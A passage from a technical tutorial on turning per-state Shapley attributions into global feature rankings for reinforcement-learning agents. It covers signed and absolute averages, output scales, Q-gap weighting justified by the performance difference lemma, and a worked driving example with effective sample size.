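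Recomputing the baseline also changes the mean absolute value, from 0.5 to 0.375. With a recomputed baseline, if an action occurs in a fraction p of cases and one feature fully decides it, the feature's mean absolute value is 2p(1 − p). If an analyst puts nearly all the weight on near-collisions, where the car always brakes, p is almost 1. The obstacle sensor then scores almost zero, because braking hardly varies within those states, whereas it scores 0.5 with the original baseline. The original baseline therefore seems better for finding out what drives an agent in critical states. A recomputed baseline suits the narrower question of which features explain the differences among the agent's decisions in those states.

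### Scoring the action taken

The contributions in a signed mean don't cancel when they explain the probability of the correct label, because that label changes from case to case. The global score in the disease and treatment example is a mean of this kind, and *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses the same score. For an agent, the equivalent is to average each feature's contribution to the probability of the action the agent takes. The obstacle sensor contributes +0.5 to braking when the car brakes and +0.5 to driving on when it doesn't, so its average is 0.5.

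With conditional filling-in and equal weights over visited states, no feature can have a negative average of this kind. Averaging v_s(C) over the actions taken gives the sum over actions of E[(E[π(S,a) | S_C])²], which never decreases when another feature becomes visible. The features' average scores add up to the sum over actions of the variance of π(S,a), which measures how much the agent's behaviour varies between states. With unequal state weights, the averages are guaranteed to be non-negative only if the baseline and the filling-in also use the weighted distribution.

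This average seems underused for agents with a few discrete actions. It needs no absolute values, and each feature's share of the total has a clear meaning. It does not work for continuous actions such as a wheel speed, which have no probabilities to explain.

### Absolute values and their costs

Most researchers take absolute values instead, though Whitehouse and colleagues name the mean squared SHAP value as another common choice. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes that practitioners usually discard features with small mean absolute SHAP values.

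An example from Engelhardt and colleagues shows why dropping the sign makes sense. In Swimmer, a simulated robot with two motorised joints, one velocity reading contributes strongly to the first motor's action. The reading's score switches between positive and negative as the motor reverses direction. Engelhardt and colleagues warn against reading these jumps as changes in importance, because the score follows the sign of the action. Its absolute value stays large whichever way the motor turns.

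Taking absolute values of attributions discards the direction of each feature's effect. Reporting the correlation between each feature's value and its attribution restores some of that information, at least when the attribution rises or falls steadily as the feature's value increases.

Taking absolute values also breaks the efficiency property. If two features contribute +0.6 and −0.5, the output is 0.1 above the baseline, but the absolute values add up to 1.1. Some analysts divide each feature's mean absolute value by the total for all features, as Främling does to compare methods. The resulting percentages are convenient for plotting, but they are not shares of the agent's output or behavior.

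Estimation error causes a less visible problem. Errors in a signed mean cancel as the number of states grows, but absolute values make every error positive. If a feature has no effect and its estimated scores contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, its expected mean absolute value is

$$\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

Scoring a million states instead of a thousand doesn't reduce this. With σ = 0.05, a useless feature gets 0.040 and a feature whose true score has magnitude 0.03 in every state gets 0.047, so the two look almost equally important. The useless feature can rank higher if its estimates are noisier.

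This noise can affect even a feature that the agent ignores. The sampling method that Beechey and colleagues outline estimates each gain by drawing one random state with the feature visible and another with it hidden. The two states usually differ in other ways, so the estimated gain is rarely zero. More draws per state reduce σ and therefore the bias.

The bias from noise is easier to correct with mean squares. Noise with variance σ² adds σ² to the mean square, and the analyst can avoid this by estimating every score twice with independent random draws and averaging the product of the two estimates. But squaring gives more weight to features with rare, large effects. A feature that scores 0.2 in every state has a higher mean absolute value than one that scores 0.8 in a tenth of the states and zero elsewhere (0.2 against 0.08), but a lower mean square (0.04 against 0.064).

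Whitehouse and colleagues offer a more general correction for both measures, with confidence intervals. Because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where the scores of irrelevant features lie, they replace |x| with |x| tanh(β|x|) and increase β with the sample size. This function is smooth at zero and close to |x| elsewhere. Their intervals assume independent observations, so they would probably be too narrow for consecutive states from the same episode.

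A feature's effects can cancel within its Shapley value, before the analyst takes absolute values. In Hiabu and colleagues' example model, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the effect of x₁ alone is +0.4 and its half of the interaction with x₂ is −0.4, so its Shapley value is zero even though x₁ affects the output. Their alternative computes main effects and interactions separately, splits each interaction equally among the features involved, and adds up the absolute values for each feature. Exact computation is feasible for models made of small decision trees, but the number of possible interactions makes it impractical for most neural networks.

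Främling questions whether mean absolute Shapley values measure importance at all. In a linear model, a feature's mean absolute Shapley value equals the absolute value of its coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. A feature that hardly varies therefore scores low even if the output is very sensitive to it. This matters for agents because many of them have the task of keeping something constant. The better a controller holds the pressure in a tank steady, the lower the pressure scores in the states the controller visits.

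Främling's own measure, *contextual importance*, varies one feature across its whole range while the others stay fixed, and divides the resulting range of outputs by the largest possible output range. This avoids the problem, but the agent may never be able to reach some of the varied states. For a controller, reporting the two results side by side may be enough, since a reading can have little influence in normal operation even if the controller responds to it most strongly.

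### Probabilities, log-odds and shares

A ranking can also change with the scale of the output, for example between probabilities and log-odds. The *log-odds* of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which ranges from minus to plus infinity. Suppose that on open carpet the dirt sensor raises the log-odds of going forward by 3, from 4 to 7, and that near a corner the distance to the wall raises the log-odds of turning by 2, from −1 to 1. The dirt sensor has the larger effect on the log-odds scale. In probabilities, the distance has the larger effect, 0.46 (from 0.27 to 0.73) compared with 0.017 (from 0.982 to 0.999) for the dirt sensor.

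*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared Shapley explanations of three outputs of the same classifier: a linear score such as the log-odds, the probability, and the final yes-or-no decision. For simple classifiers with two independent features, the explanations could differ in the baseline, the sign of a feature's contribution and which feature mattered most. These differences carried over to global importance.

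A feature's Shapley values for the score and the probability can differ in sign because learning the feature's value also removes uncertainty. In a probit model, the probability is the standard normal distribution function of a linear score. Suppose the score is 1 + x₁ + x₂, where the features have mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1. When both features are at their means, their Shapley values for the score are zero, but Kumar and Chandran's formulas give values of about +0.14 and +0.05 for the probability. Learning that a feature is at its mean rules out extreme values that could have reversed the decision, so the expected probability rises.

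Another drawback of explaining the yes-or-no decision is that its Shapley values jump at the decision boundary. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value has the same problem. When two actions have nearly equal Q-values, a tiny change in the state can change the explanation completely.

Probabilities are usually the better scale for explaining what an agent does, because a large change in log-odds may not alter its behaviour. Log-odds are useful when small probabilities matter. A 2% chance of driving off a ledge differs from a 0.1% chance by only 0.019 in probability, but it is far worse if the agent faces the choice hundreds of times.

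Some analysts may want to remove scale altogether by dividing the scores in each state by their total size, so that every state's shares add up to one. This gives a state where nothing matters as much influence as a state where everything does. Suppose that the vacuum cleaner meets one critical state for every 19 routine ones:

| | Battery charge | Dirt sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score in the critical state | 0.6 | 0.2 |
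| Absolute score in each routine state | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Mean absolute score | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Mean share after dividing within each state | 0.275 | 0.725 |

The dirt sensor moves into first place because of scores so small that they could easily be estimation noise. Even an agent that always takes the same action would get a full ranking this way.

Dividing within states is a hidden form of weighting. Let T(s) be the sum of the absolute scores in state *s*. Then

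$$w(s)\,\frac{|\phi_i(s)|}{T(s)} = \frac{w(s)}{T(s)}\,|\phi_i(s)|$$

so the result is the same as dividing the state's weight by T(s). If the analyst has chosen larger weights for critical states and the scores are also larger there, the division partly or wholly undoes that choice. Shares are reasonable for someone who wants to know which feature has the most influence on a typical decision. Even then it makes sense to leave out states in which T(s) is close to zero.

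### Several actions at once

With discrete actions, each feature has a score for each action. The action probabilities add up to one, so a feature's scores across the actions add up to zero in every state. A signed average over all the actions is therefore zero for every feature and can't be used to rank them.

A 2 × 2 grid from Beechey and colleagues shows how the alternatives differ. In one state the agent goes north, and its features are the square's index and its colour:

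| Feature | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | +0.625 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Colour | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.125 |

For the action taken, the index is five times as important as the colour. Averaging absolute values over all four actions reduces the ratio to 2.5, because the colour gets credit for making west, the wrong action in this state, more likely. This average measures how much a feature affects the agent's choice in any direction. People usually want to know how much a feature supports what the agent did, and the score for the action taken measures that.

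Continuous actions raise the problem of units. Suppose that the vacuum cleaner sets a wheel speed and a brush power between 0 and 1. The standard deviations of these settings over the visited states are 10 cm/s and 0.2. The second and third columns of the table give mean absolute attributions, and the rest give different averages of the two:

| Feature | Wheel speed | Brush power | Plain average, speed in cm/s | Plain average, speed in m/s | Average after dividing by standard deviations |
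|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to wall | 6 cm/s | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Dirt sensor | 1 cm/s | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.080 | 0.43 |

Changing from centimetres to metres reverses the plain ranking, so the plain average is meaningless. The last column uses the formula of Engelhardt and colleagues. For an agent with A action dimensions, the importance of feature *j* is

$$FI_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{k=1}^{A} \frac{FI_{j,k}}{\sigma(a_k)}, \qquad FI_{j,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\phi_{j,k}^{(n)}\big|$$

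where φ is the SHAP value of feature *j* for action dimension *k* in the *n*th of N states, and σ(a_k) is the standard deviation of that action dimension. A score of 0.3 means that the feature typically moves an action by 0.3 of its standard deviation. Units no longer matter, and an action with a wide range no longer dominates.

The formula gives every action dimension equal influence, whatever its consequences. A motor that keeps a robot upright counts as much as one that makes it slightly faster. A motor that barely moves also counts as much as the others, because dividing by its tiny standard deviation enlarges the scores. Engelhardt and colleagues found that features with high scores on this measure mattered more for the return in most of their tasks, but there were clear exceptions.

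Averaging over many action dimensions can also hide a feature that mainly affects one of them. In Swimmer, one reading matters mainly for the first motor and another mainly for the second. The ant-like robot has eight action dimensions, so a feature that moved one of them by 0.6 standard deviations and no others would score 0.075, below a feature that moved all eight by 0.1. Publishing the separate values FI_{j,k}/σ(a_k) next to the average takes little extra work and lets readers see such cases.

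An analyst who uses state weights in FI_{j,k} can also weight σ(a_k), or compute it over all visited states without weights. If the wheels move much more in critical states than in routine ones while the brush behaves the same in both, a weighted standard deviation reduces the wheels' influence on the ranking. The unweighted version avoids this and is consistent with keeping the original baseline, since both describe the agent's usual behaviour.

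## Choosing how much each state counts

A feature's global importance depends on how strongly it affects the agent's choices, how often the agent makes those choices and how much is at stake in them. Local attributions measure only the strength of the effect, so the sample of states and the state weights have to account for the other two factors.

### Visits and stakes

States from a log of the agent's own runs already appear in proportion to their frequency, so their weights only need to reflect the stakes. For states drawn at random, or from a log without duplicates, the weight should be the frequency times the stakes. Multiplying the weights of logged states by frequency would count frequency twice. The vacuum cleaner's log holds 19 open-carpet states for every low-battery one, so this mistake would give open carpet 361 times as much influence as low battery, instead of 19 times.

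How often a state occurs is, on its own, a poor guide to its importance. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) give the example of CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart to balance a pole on it. The pole is upright most of the time, but the agent's decisions matter most when the pole is about to fall. To test a ranking of states, they let the agent make its own decisions only in the top-ranked states and repeat its previous action everywhere else. Ranking by frequency seemed to work well when they counted the states in which the agent decided for itself, but an agent that does so in its most common states does so most of the time. When they counted steps instead, this ranking did much worse than their own, which is described later in this section.

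In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) pick out "strategic states" that many of the agent's likely paths pass through, such as the doorways in a four-room environment. A doorway helps people follow where the agent is going, but the agent may have little to decide there, so strategic states seem a weak basis for weighting features.

### Measures based on Q-values

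The most common measure of stakes is the Q-gap:

$$\Delta(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) used this formula for a trained teacher agent that may advise a learner only a limited number of times. The teacher saves its advice for states with a large gap. Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to Clouse, who had earlier used it to estimate a learner's confidence. They computed it from the teacher's fully learned Q-values, and argue that this makes it a better indicator of a state's importance than of confidence.

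Amir and Amir (2018) applied the measure to explaining agents in *HIGHLIGHTS*. Their algorithm takes 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man played by an agent and compiles five short clips around states with large gaps. People who saw these clips picked the better of two agents more often than people who saw random clips. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* combines such clips with saliency maps, which a later section covers. Amir and Amir deliberately leave how often states occur out of the measure, but warn that viewers may then give too much weight to rare events.

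Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average Q-value instead of the lowest:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

where |A| is the number of actions. This is the cost of choosing at random instead of choosing the best action.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) weights each state by V(s) − min Q(s,a), where V(s) is the expected return from the state under the agent's policy. Its method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. VIPER draws training examples in proportion to this weight, so training concentrates on the decisions where a mistake would greatly reduce the expected return.

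The three measures can disagree. Suppose the vacuum cleaner docks with probability 0.9 when its battery is low. At the top of a staircase, it chooses each of the three safe actions with equal probability, and on open carpet it always goes forward.

| State | Q: forward | Q: left | Q: right | Q: dock | Q-gap | Best minus average | State value minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery | −10 | −10 | −10 | 40 | 50 | 37.5 | 45 |
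| Top of stairs | −10 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Open carpet | 40 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The Q-gap gives the low battery and the stairs equal weight. Best minus average gives the low battery three times the weight of the stairs, because only one action is right when the battery is low and only one is wrong on the stairs. This weight also depends on how the designers divide up the actions. If they replaced "turn left" with ten different left turns, the average on the stairs would rise and the weight would fall, but the Q-gap would stay at 50. State value minus worst equals the Q-gap whenever the agent takes the best action. It is lower than the Q-gap for the low battery because the agent makes the mistake a tenth of the time.

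Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply the Q-gap by a second term. The best of several they tried was a goal term, |V(s)/V(s_final)|, which compares the value of the current state with that of the goal. They used it to rank runs collected throughout an agent's training. In a simulated moon landing, the top five runs by the Q-gap alone averaged 117 points and used all 1,000 permitted steps. With the goal term, the top five averaged 207 points and took 319 steps.

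The goal term clearly helped to find successful runs, but explaining one finished agent is a different task. The term seems a poor choice for a feature ranking because it can lower the weight of states in which the agent is in trouble. It also changes if designers add a constant to every reward in an endless task, even though this doesn't change the Q-gap or the best action.

### Why the Q-gap is a reasonable weight

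The best argument for the Q-gap comes from the *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ the policy it follows when some features are hidden in every state, and J the expected return from the start of an episode. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d'}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi(s,a) - \pi'(s,a)\big)\,Q(s,a)\Big]$$

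where the Q-values are those of the original policy, and d′ is the visitation distribution of the altered policy, with later steps discounted by γ. The proof hands over control one step at a time:

1. Let the altered policy choose only the first action. The expected loss is the sum in the formula, evaluated at the starting state, because a Q-value assumes that the original policy takes over afterwards.
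2. Let the altered policy choose the second action too. The additional loss is the same sum, evaluated at the state that the altered policy has reached by then, times γ.
3. Continue for every later step. The total loss is a discounted sum along the altered agent's path. The discounts 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is why this factor stands in front of the average.

Hiding features moves probability from some actions to others. The amount it moves is the *total variation*, TV(s) = ½ Σ|π(s,a) − π′(s,a)|. At worst, all of it moves from the best action to the worst, so the loss in a state is at most TV(s) times the Q-gap:

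$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d'}\big[\mathrm{TV}(s)\,\Delta(s)\big]$$

In the earlier example, hiding the battery reading at 5% charge lowered the probability of docking from 0.90 to 0.15. With a Q-gap of 50, moving that 0.75 of probability to other actions can lower the expected return by at most 37.5 points. The loss here is exactly 37.5 because the other three actions have the same Q-value.

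The bound has the same form as a weighted average of attributions: the size of an effect on behaviour, times the stakes. For behaviour attributions, the connection is exact enough to write down. If the analyst hides every feature, efficiency implies that the change in each action's probability is the sum of the features' attributions φᵢ(s,a). The total variation is therefore at most the sum of their absolute sizes, and

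$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d'}\Big[\Delta(s)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\phi_i(s,a)|\Big]$$

Each feature's term is its mean absolute attribution, weighted by the Q-gap. Ranking by these terms orders the features by how much they contribute to an upper bound on the loss. The actual loss may be much smaller, and the features may contribute to it in different proportions.

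Bastani and colleagues prove a version of the lemma for episodes of T steps, in which T replaces 1/(1 − γ). They also construct a task that shows why equal weights can mislead. One imitator chooses a different action from the original agent in a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, yet it loses the entire reward of T points. Another chooses a different action in a constant share of steps and loses less than one point. Counting these differences equally would rank the first imitator higher.

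### Whose visits to count

The lemma averages over the states that the altered agent visits, but an analyst usually has a log of the original agent. Averaging over that log instead can give a very different weight. Suppose that the vacuum cleaner always turns for home at 30% charge. Cleaning for one more step barely reduces the return, because the Q-value assumes that the agent will turn for home on the next step. Every state in the log where the battery matters therefore has a small Q-gap, and the battery gets little weight. If the battery reading were permanently missing, the vacuum cleaner would keep going until it stopped in the middle of the room and lost fifty points. The states with large Q-gaps would all be in these new runs, which the log doesn't include.

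A bound that uses the original visitation distribution d needs an additional term. Changed actions can lead the agent to different states, and the total variation between d and d′ is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average of TV(s) over d. If G is the largest Q-gap in any state, then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\mathrm{TV}(s)\,\Delta(s)\big] + \frac{\gamma\,G}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\mathrm{TV}(s)\big]$$

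With γ = 0.99, the first average is multiplied by 100 and the second by 9,900 times G. The added term counts every change in behaviour equally, even where little is at stake, because any change might lead to the most dangerous state. This is a worst case and will usually be far too pessimistic, but it means that Q-gap weights on logged states guarantee very little about an agent that permanently loses a feature. They do limit the average loss from hiding features for a single step.

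Analysts can reduce the problem by adding states from altered runs. VIPER collects training states from runs of its own decision trees, so its training data include situations that the trees' mistakes lead to. For a feature ranking, analysts could run the agent with random groups of features hidden and score the states it reaches.

### When the Q-gap misleads

The worst action in a state may be one the agent would never take. A car can swerve off the road at almost any moment, so its Q-gap is large in almost every state and the weights are nearly equal. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem for tasks with many possible actions and suggest using the variance of the Q-values or a measure of regret instead.

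Another solution is to compute the gap over only the actions whose probability changes when features are hidden, since the derivation shows that the bound still holds. At the top of the stairs, the gap of 50 is appropriate if hiding some feature would make the vacuum cleaner go forward. Otherwise, the gap among the remaining actions is zero. An analyst who computes Shapley values already evaluates the policy with many groups of features hidden, so finding the actions whose probability changes takes little extra work.

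Q-values for bad actions are also often unreliable, because a trained agent rarely tries them. Taking the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates increases the error in the gap. If all four of the vacuum cleaner's actions are equally good, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the true gap is zero but the estimated gap averages about 2.1σ. With the 18 actions of a full Atari controller, it averages about 3.6σ. Routine states then get substantial weight, and there are usually many of them.

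An analyst with two independent estimates of the Q-values can use one to choose the best and worst actions and the other to measure the difference between them. In a state where every action has the same value, the measured difference averages zero. With a simulator, the analyst can also force each action for one step, let the agent continue from there, and average the returns for each action.

Even Q-values that look accurate reflect only what the agent has learned about how much each state matters. Huang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has not learned that stopping at a red light is critical. Its Q-gap at red lights would be small, so a weighted ranking would give little weight to the traffic light in the states that an auditor cares about most. They propose showing people an agent's critical states to help them spot such errors. But in their study of Pong with 72 participants,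 leaving out a critical state did not significantly reduce people's stated trust in the agent, whereas showing a wrong action did, and this may be because people do not notice what is missing.

Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance values of several agents so that the result depends less on any one agent. They also found that viewers significantly preferred their clips to the alternatives only for the best-trained of three agents. One possible explanation they give is that the other two had less accurate Q-values.

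### Agents without Q-values

Many agents learn a policy directly and have no Q-values. If the agent has an estimate of V, Huang and colleagues suggest trying each action for one step in a simulator and using the value of the resulting state in place of the Q-value. Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability as its Q-value. The Q-gap is then the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest action probabilities.

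A related measure is the *entropy* of the policy, H(s) = −Σ π(s,a) log π(s,a), which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if its entropy is low. They trained their agents to earn a high return while acting as randomly as possible, so entropy should be low only where the choice of action matters. They still found the measure based on Q-values more reliable, because an agent can exploit quirks of its environment to raise its entropy. Agents trained without this incentive to act randomly may become almost deterministic, which makes every state look critical.

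A policy may have low entropy in a state where the choice of action hardly matters. The vacuum cleaner in the table, for example, always goes forward on open carpet, so its entropy there is zero. Its entropy is 0.43 with a low battery and 1.10 at the top of the stairs, where a mistake loses 50 points. The rule therefore ranks open carpet as the most critical of the three states. The gap between log-probabilities has the same weakness, and it becomes infinite when an action has probability zero.

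The sign of the measure also needs checking. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) state in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* that they maximise negative entropy to find states where the policy strongly favours some actions. However, the formula they print is ordinary entropy, and maximising that would select the states where the policy's action probabilities are closest to equal.

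Some researchers do want those states. In *CARL*, Shen and colleagues measure the criticality of a state by resampling the agent's action there:

$$C(s) = \operatorname{std}_{a\sim\pi(s,\cdot)}\big[R(s,a)\big]$$

where R(s,a) is the final reward if the agent takes action *a* and then continues deterministically. For their web-searching agent, this measure was close to zero in over half of the states and above 0.4 in about a tenth. For a reward of either 0 or 1, a value above 0.4 means that the agent's chance of success from that state was between 20% and 80%, depending only on which action it happened to sample.

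Resampling takes a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues use high entropy to identify critical states instead, the reverse of Huang and colleagues' rule. Critical states had higher entropy in their experiment, with an effect size equivalent to a random critical state having higher entropy than a random non-critical one about 71% of the time. Training on the states selected by high entropy gave better results than standard training and updated the agent on 72% fewer actions.

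The two rules can give the same state very different weights. When a vacuum cleaner has learned to dock reliably at 5% charge, that state has a large Q-gap, but its entropy is low and the action doesn't vary under resampling. The Q-gap is therefore useful for finding which features help the agent avoid serious mistakes, while resampling is useful for finding which features decide the action when the agent's choice is still uncertain. Resampling is also easier to apply to language model agents, because there is no complete list of possible actions from which to find the worst.

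Other methods learn the importance of each step. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict an episode's final reward from its steps, then measures how much each step contributes to the prediction. This needs only recorded episodes, but Cheng and colleagues note in their survey that such methods depend heavily on the quality of the recordings and provide little information about states outside them. The model can also give weight to a state that merely signals success. If the vacuum cleaner passes a certain lamp only on good runs, the lamp predicts a high return even if the agent has nothing to decide there.

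In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) train a second network that makes the agent act randomly at as many steps as it can without lowering the final reward. The critical steps are those where the agent has to keep control. Like Huang and colleagues' formula, this method measures the harm done by random actions, but it also accounts for the fact that several random steps may do more harm together than separately.

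Pouget and colleagues adapt a method that programmers use to find bugs. It treats the agent as a black box:

1. Choose a default action, such as repeating the previous one, and a reward that counts as a pass.
2. Run the agent many times. Whenever it reaches a new state, replace its action with the default with a fixed probability, and keep to that choice for the rest of the run.
3. For each state, compare how often the default action occurs in failing and passing runs.

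One of the four formulas that they combine is called Tarantula:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{F(s)}{F(s) + P(s)}$$

Here F(s) is the share of failing runs through state *s* that used the default action there, and P(s) is the same share for passing runs. The paper defines these symbols using runs that kept the agent's own action, which would reverse the order, so the definitions here use the default action instead. If the default was used in 60% of failing runs through *s* and 20% of passing ones, the score is 0.75.

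These scores can rank states, but they make poor weights. A state where the default makes no difference scores 0.5, so it would count two thirds as much as the important state. A better weight would be the difference in pass rate between the agent's own action and the default, because it is zero when the choice doesn't matter.

In CartPole, the agent had to make its own decisions in 31% of states to recover 90% of its performance, compared with 65% when Pouget and colleagues chose the states at random. The results for Atari games were less clear. The agent reached the 90% mark in 17 games, but in 13 of them it had to make its own decisions in more than 80% of steps. In six other games it never reached the mark. Pouget and colleagues explain that these games have so many possible screens that many never came up while they computed the ranking, and that grouping similar screens did not always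 reduce the number enough. Performance in these games does not seem to depend on only a few critical moments, so an analyst should measure how much the decision in each state matters before assuming that most states are routine.

Pouget and colleagues also compared a good and a bad CartPole agent, and found that the two agents agreed on 80% of actions in the top tenth of states. Most of their differences were in lower-ranked states. An analyst who gives nearly all the weight to critical states could therefore miss why one agent outperforms another.

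### Counting the stakes twice

A weight for the stakes is appropriate only if the local scores don't already contain them, and outcome attributions do. With some features hidden in a single state, the expected return is the average Q-value of the actions that the agent would then choose. By linearity, each feature's outcome attribution is therefore

$$\phi_i^{\text{outcome}}(s) = \sum_a Q(s,a)\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

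where φᵢ(s,a) is its behaviour attribution for action *a*. At the second junction in the road-sign example, the behaviour scores of each feature are +0.25 for turning left and −0.25 for turning right, and the Q-values are 9 and −1. The outcome score is 0.25 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. Multiplying the behaviour score of 0.25 by the Q-gap of 10 also gives 2.5. At the first junction the gap is zero, and so is the outcome score.

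With more than two actions, the size of the outcome score is at most the Q-gap times ½ Σ|φᵢ(s,a)|. Weighting behaviour scores by the Q-gap is therefore a rough substitute for averaging outcome scores with equal weights. Outcome scores already reflect the Q-gap, so weighting them by it again makes a state's influence grow roughly with the square of the gap.

Multiplying by the gap a second time can reverse a ranking. Suppose one feature moves 0.2 of the probability from the worst action to the best in a state with a gap of 50, and has no effect elsewhere. It is worth 10 points. Another feature moves 0.6 in each of three states with a gap of 10, so it is worth 18 points. After the second multiplication, the first feature scores 500 and the second scores 180.

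Attributions of the Q-value are also in points, but they don't necessarily measure the stakes of a decision. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that irrigates crops. Pests reduce the expected yield whatever the agent does, so they change every Q-value without changing the best amount of water. Weighting by the Q-gap doesn't correct this, because pests can also shift every Q-value on days when the amount of water matters a great deal. Explaining the difference between the Q-values of the chosen action and an alternative is better, because anything that shifts both equally cancels out. The scores then need no further weight for the stakes.

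A simple check is to imagine doubling every reward. This doubles the Q-values and the Q-gap but leaves the best action in each state unchanged. For a fixed policy, the sum of weights times scores should also double. If it quadruples, the weights and the scores both scale with the rewards, so the stakes are counted twice.

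## Computing the weighted average

The weighted average takes only a few lines of code once the analyst has chosen what the attribution scores explain, how to treat their signs and how to weight the states. Most of the work is collecting suitable states, computing attribution scores for them, and checking how much the ranking depends on chance and on the choice of weights.

### The procedure

1. Run the trained agent for many episodes, with learning switched off so that its policy stays fixed.
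2. Log every state it visits, with the episode number, the action taken and the Q-value of every action.
3. Choose the baseline data, a small set of logged states that supply values for hidden features. Draw them without weights, so that the baseline describes the agent's usual behaviour.
4. Compute the local scores of every logged state, or of a sample if scoring them all would take too long, and store them.
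5. Give each state its weight, for example the Q-gap. Include a correction if the scored states do not occur in the proportions in which the agent visits them.
6. For each feature, add up the absolute scores times the weights, and divide by the total weight.
7. Draw whole episodes at random with replacement, recompute the averages, and repeat this a thousand times or more to get error bars.
8. Repeat the calculation with other weights, including equal ones, and record where the order of the features changes.

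Only step 4 is usually slow. The later steps reuse the stored scores, so trying another set of weights costs almost nothing.

The number of episodes used varies widely. Qian and colleagues used 1,000, while Engelhardt and colleagues scored states from ten and took their baseline data from ten others. Ten episodes may be enough for a robot that repeats the same stride hundreds of times, but not for a car that encounters a pedestrian once in ten drives.

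### A driving example

In a hypothetical example, a driving agent makes ten drives, and an analyst logs ten states from each. In 95 of the 100 states the car is cruising, and in the other 5 a pedestrian is close to its path. The agent's features include the lane offset (the car's distance from the centre of its lane) and the distance to the nearest pedestrian.

| | Cruising (95 states) | Hazard (5 states) |
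|---|---|---|
| Absolute score of lane offset | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Absolute score of pedestrian distance | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Q-gap | 1 | 50 |

With the Q-gap as the weight, the total weight is 95 × 1 + 5 × 50 = 345, and the averages are

$$I_{\text{lane}} = \frac{95 \times 0.40 + 250 \times 0.10}{345} = 0.183, \qquad I_{\text{pedestrian}} = \frac{95 \times 0.02 + 250 \times 0.60}{345} = 0.440$$

An analyst who worries that a few states dominate this result might use the square root of the Q-gap instead, which makes a hazard state count about 7 times as much as a cruising state:

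| State weight | Lane offset | Pedestrian distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.385 | 0.049 |
| Square root of the Q-gap | 0.319 | 0.177 |
| Q-gap | 0.183 | 0.440 |

Lane offset ranks first when the weights are equal or proportional to the square root of the Q-gap, and pedestrian distance ranks first when they are proportional to the full Q-gap. The performance difference lemma supports weighting by the gap but not by its square root. But Q-values are estimates, and a reader who sees only the last row can't tell how much the ranking depends on them.

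The analyst should therefore publish the unweighted ranking too, along with the point at which the order flips. If each hazard state counts *r* times as much as a cruising state, the two features tie when

$$95 \times (0.40 - 0.02) = 5r \times (0.60 - 0.10)$$

which gives r ≈ 14.4. The estimated ratio is 50, so pedestrian distance stays in first place unless the Q-values overstate the ratio by a factor of more than about 3.5. Someone who thinks that hazards matter only ten times as much as cruising can see that lane offset would lead on that view.

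Real Q-gaps take many values, so there is no single ratio to vary. One option is to weight each state by Δ(s)^α and raise α from 0 (equal weights) to 1 (the Q-gap itself). In the example, the feature order flips at α ≈ 0.68.

### Effective sample size

The five hazard states have 72% of the total weight, so the weighted average contains much less information than a plain average of 100 states. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted states that would carry as much information:

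$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_s w(s)\big)^2}{\sum_s w(s)^2} = \frac{345^2}{95 \times 1^2 + 5 \times 50^2} \approx 9.5$$

If the scores are independent and all have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², and a plain average of *m* states has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². It is about 49 when the weight is the square root of the Q-gap.

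Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn that thousands of publications use this formula although it rests on rough approximations. The formula depends only on the weights, but precision also depends on the quantity being averaged, so the same weighted sample can give a good estimate of one quantity and a very poor estimate of another. In the driving example, the average for a feature with the same score in every state would have no sampling error, while the average for a feature that matters in some hazards and not in others would be based on five states.

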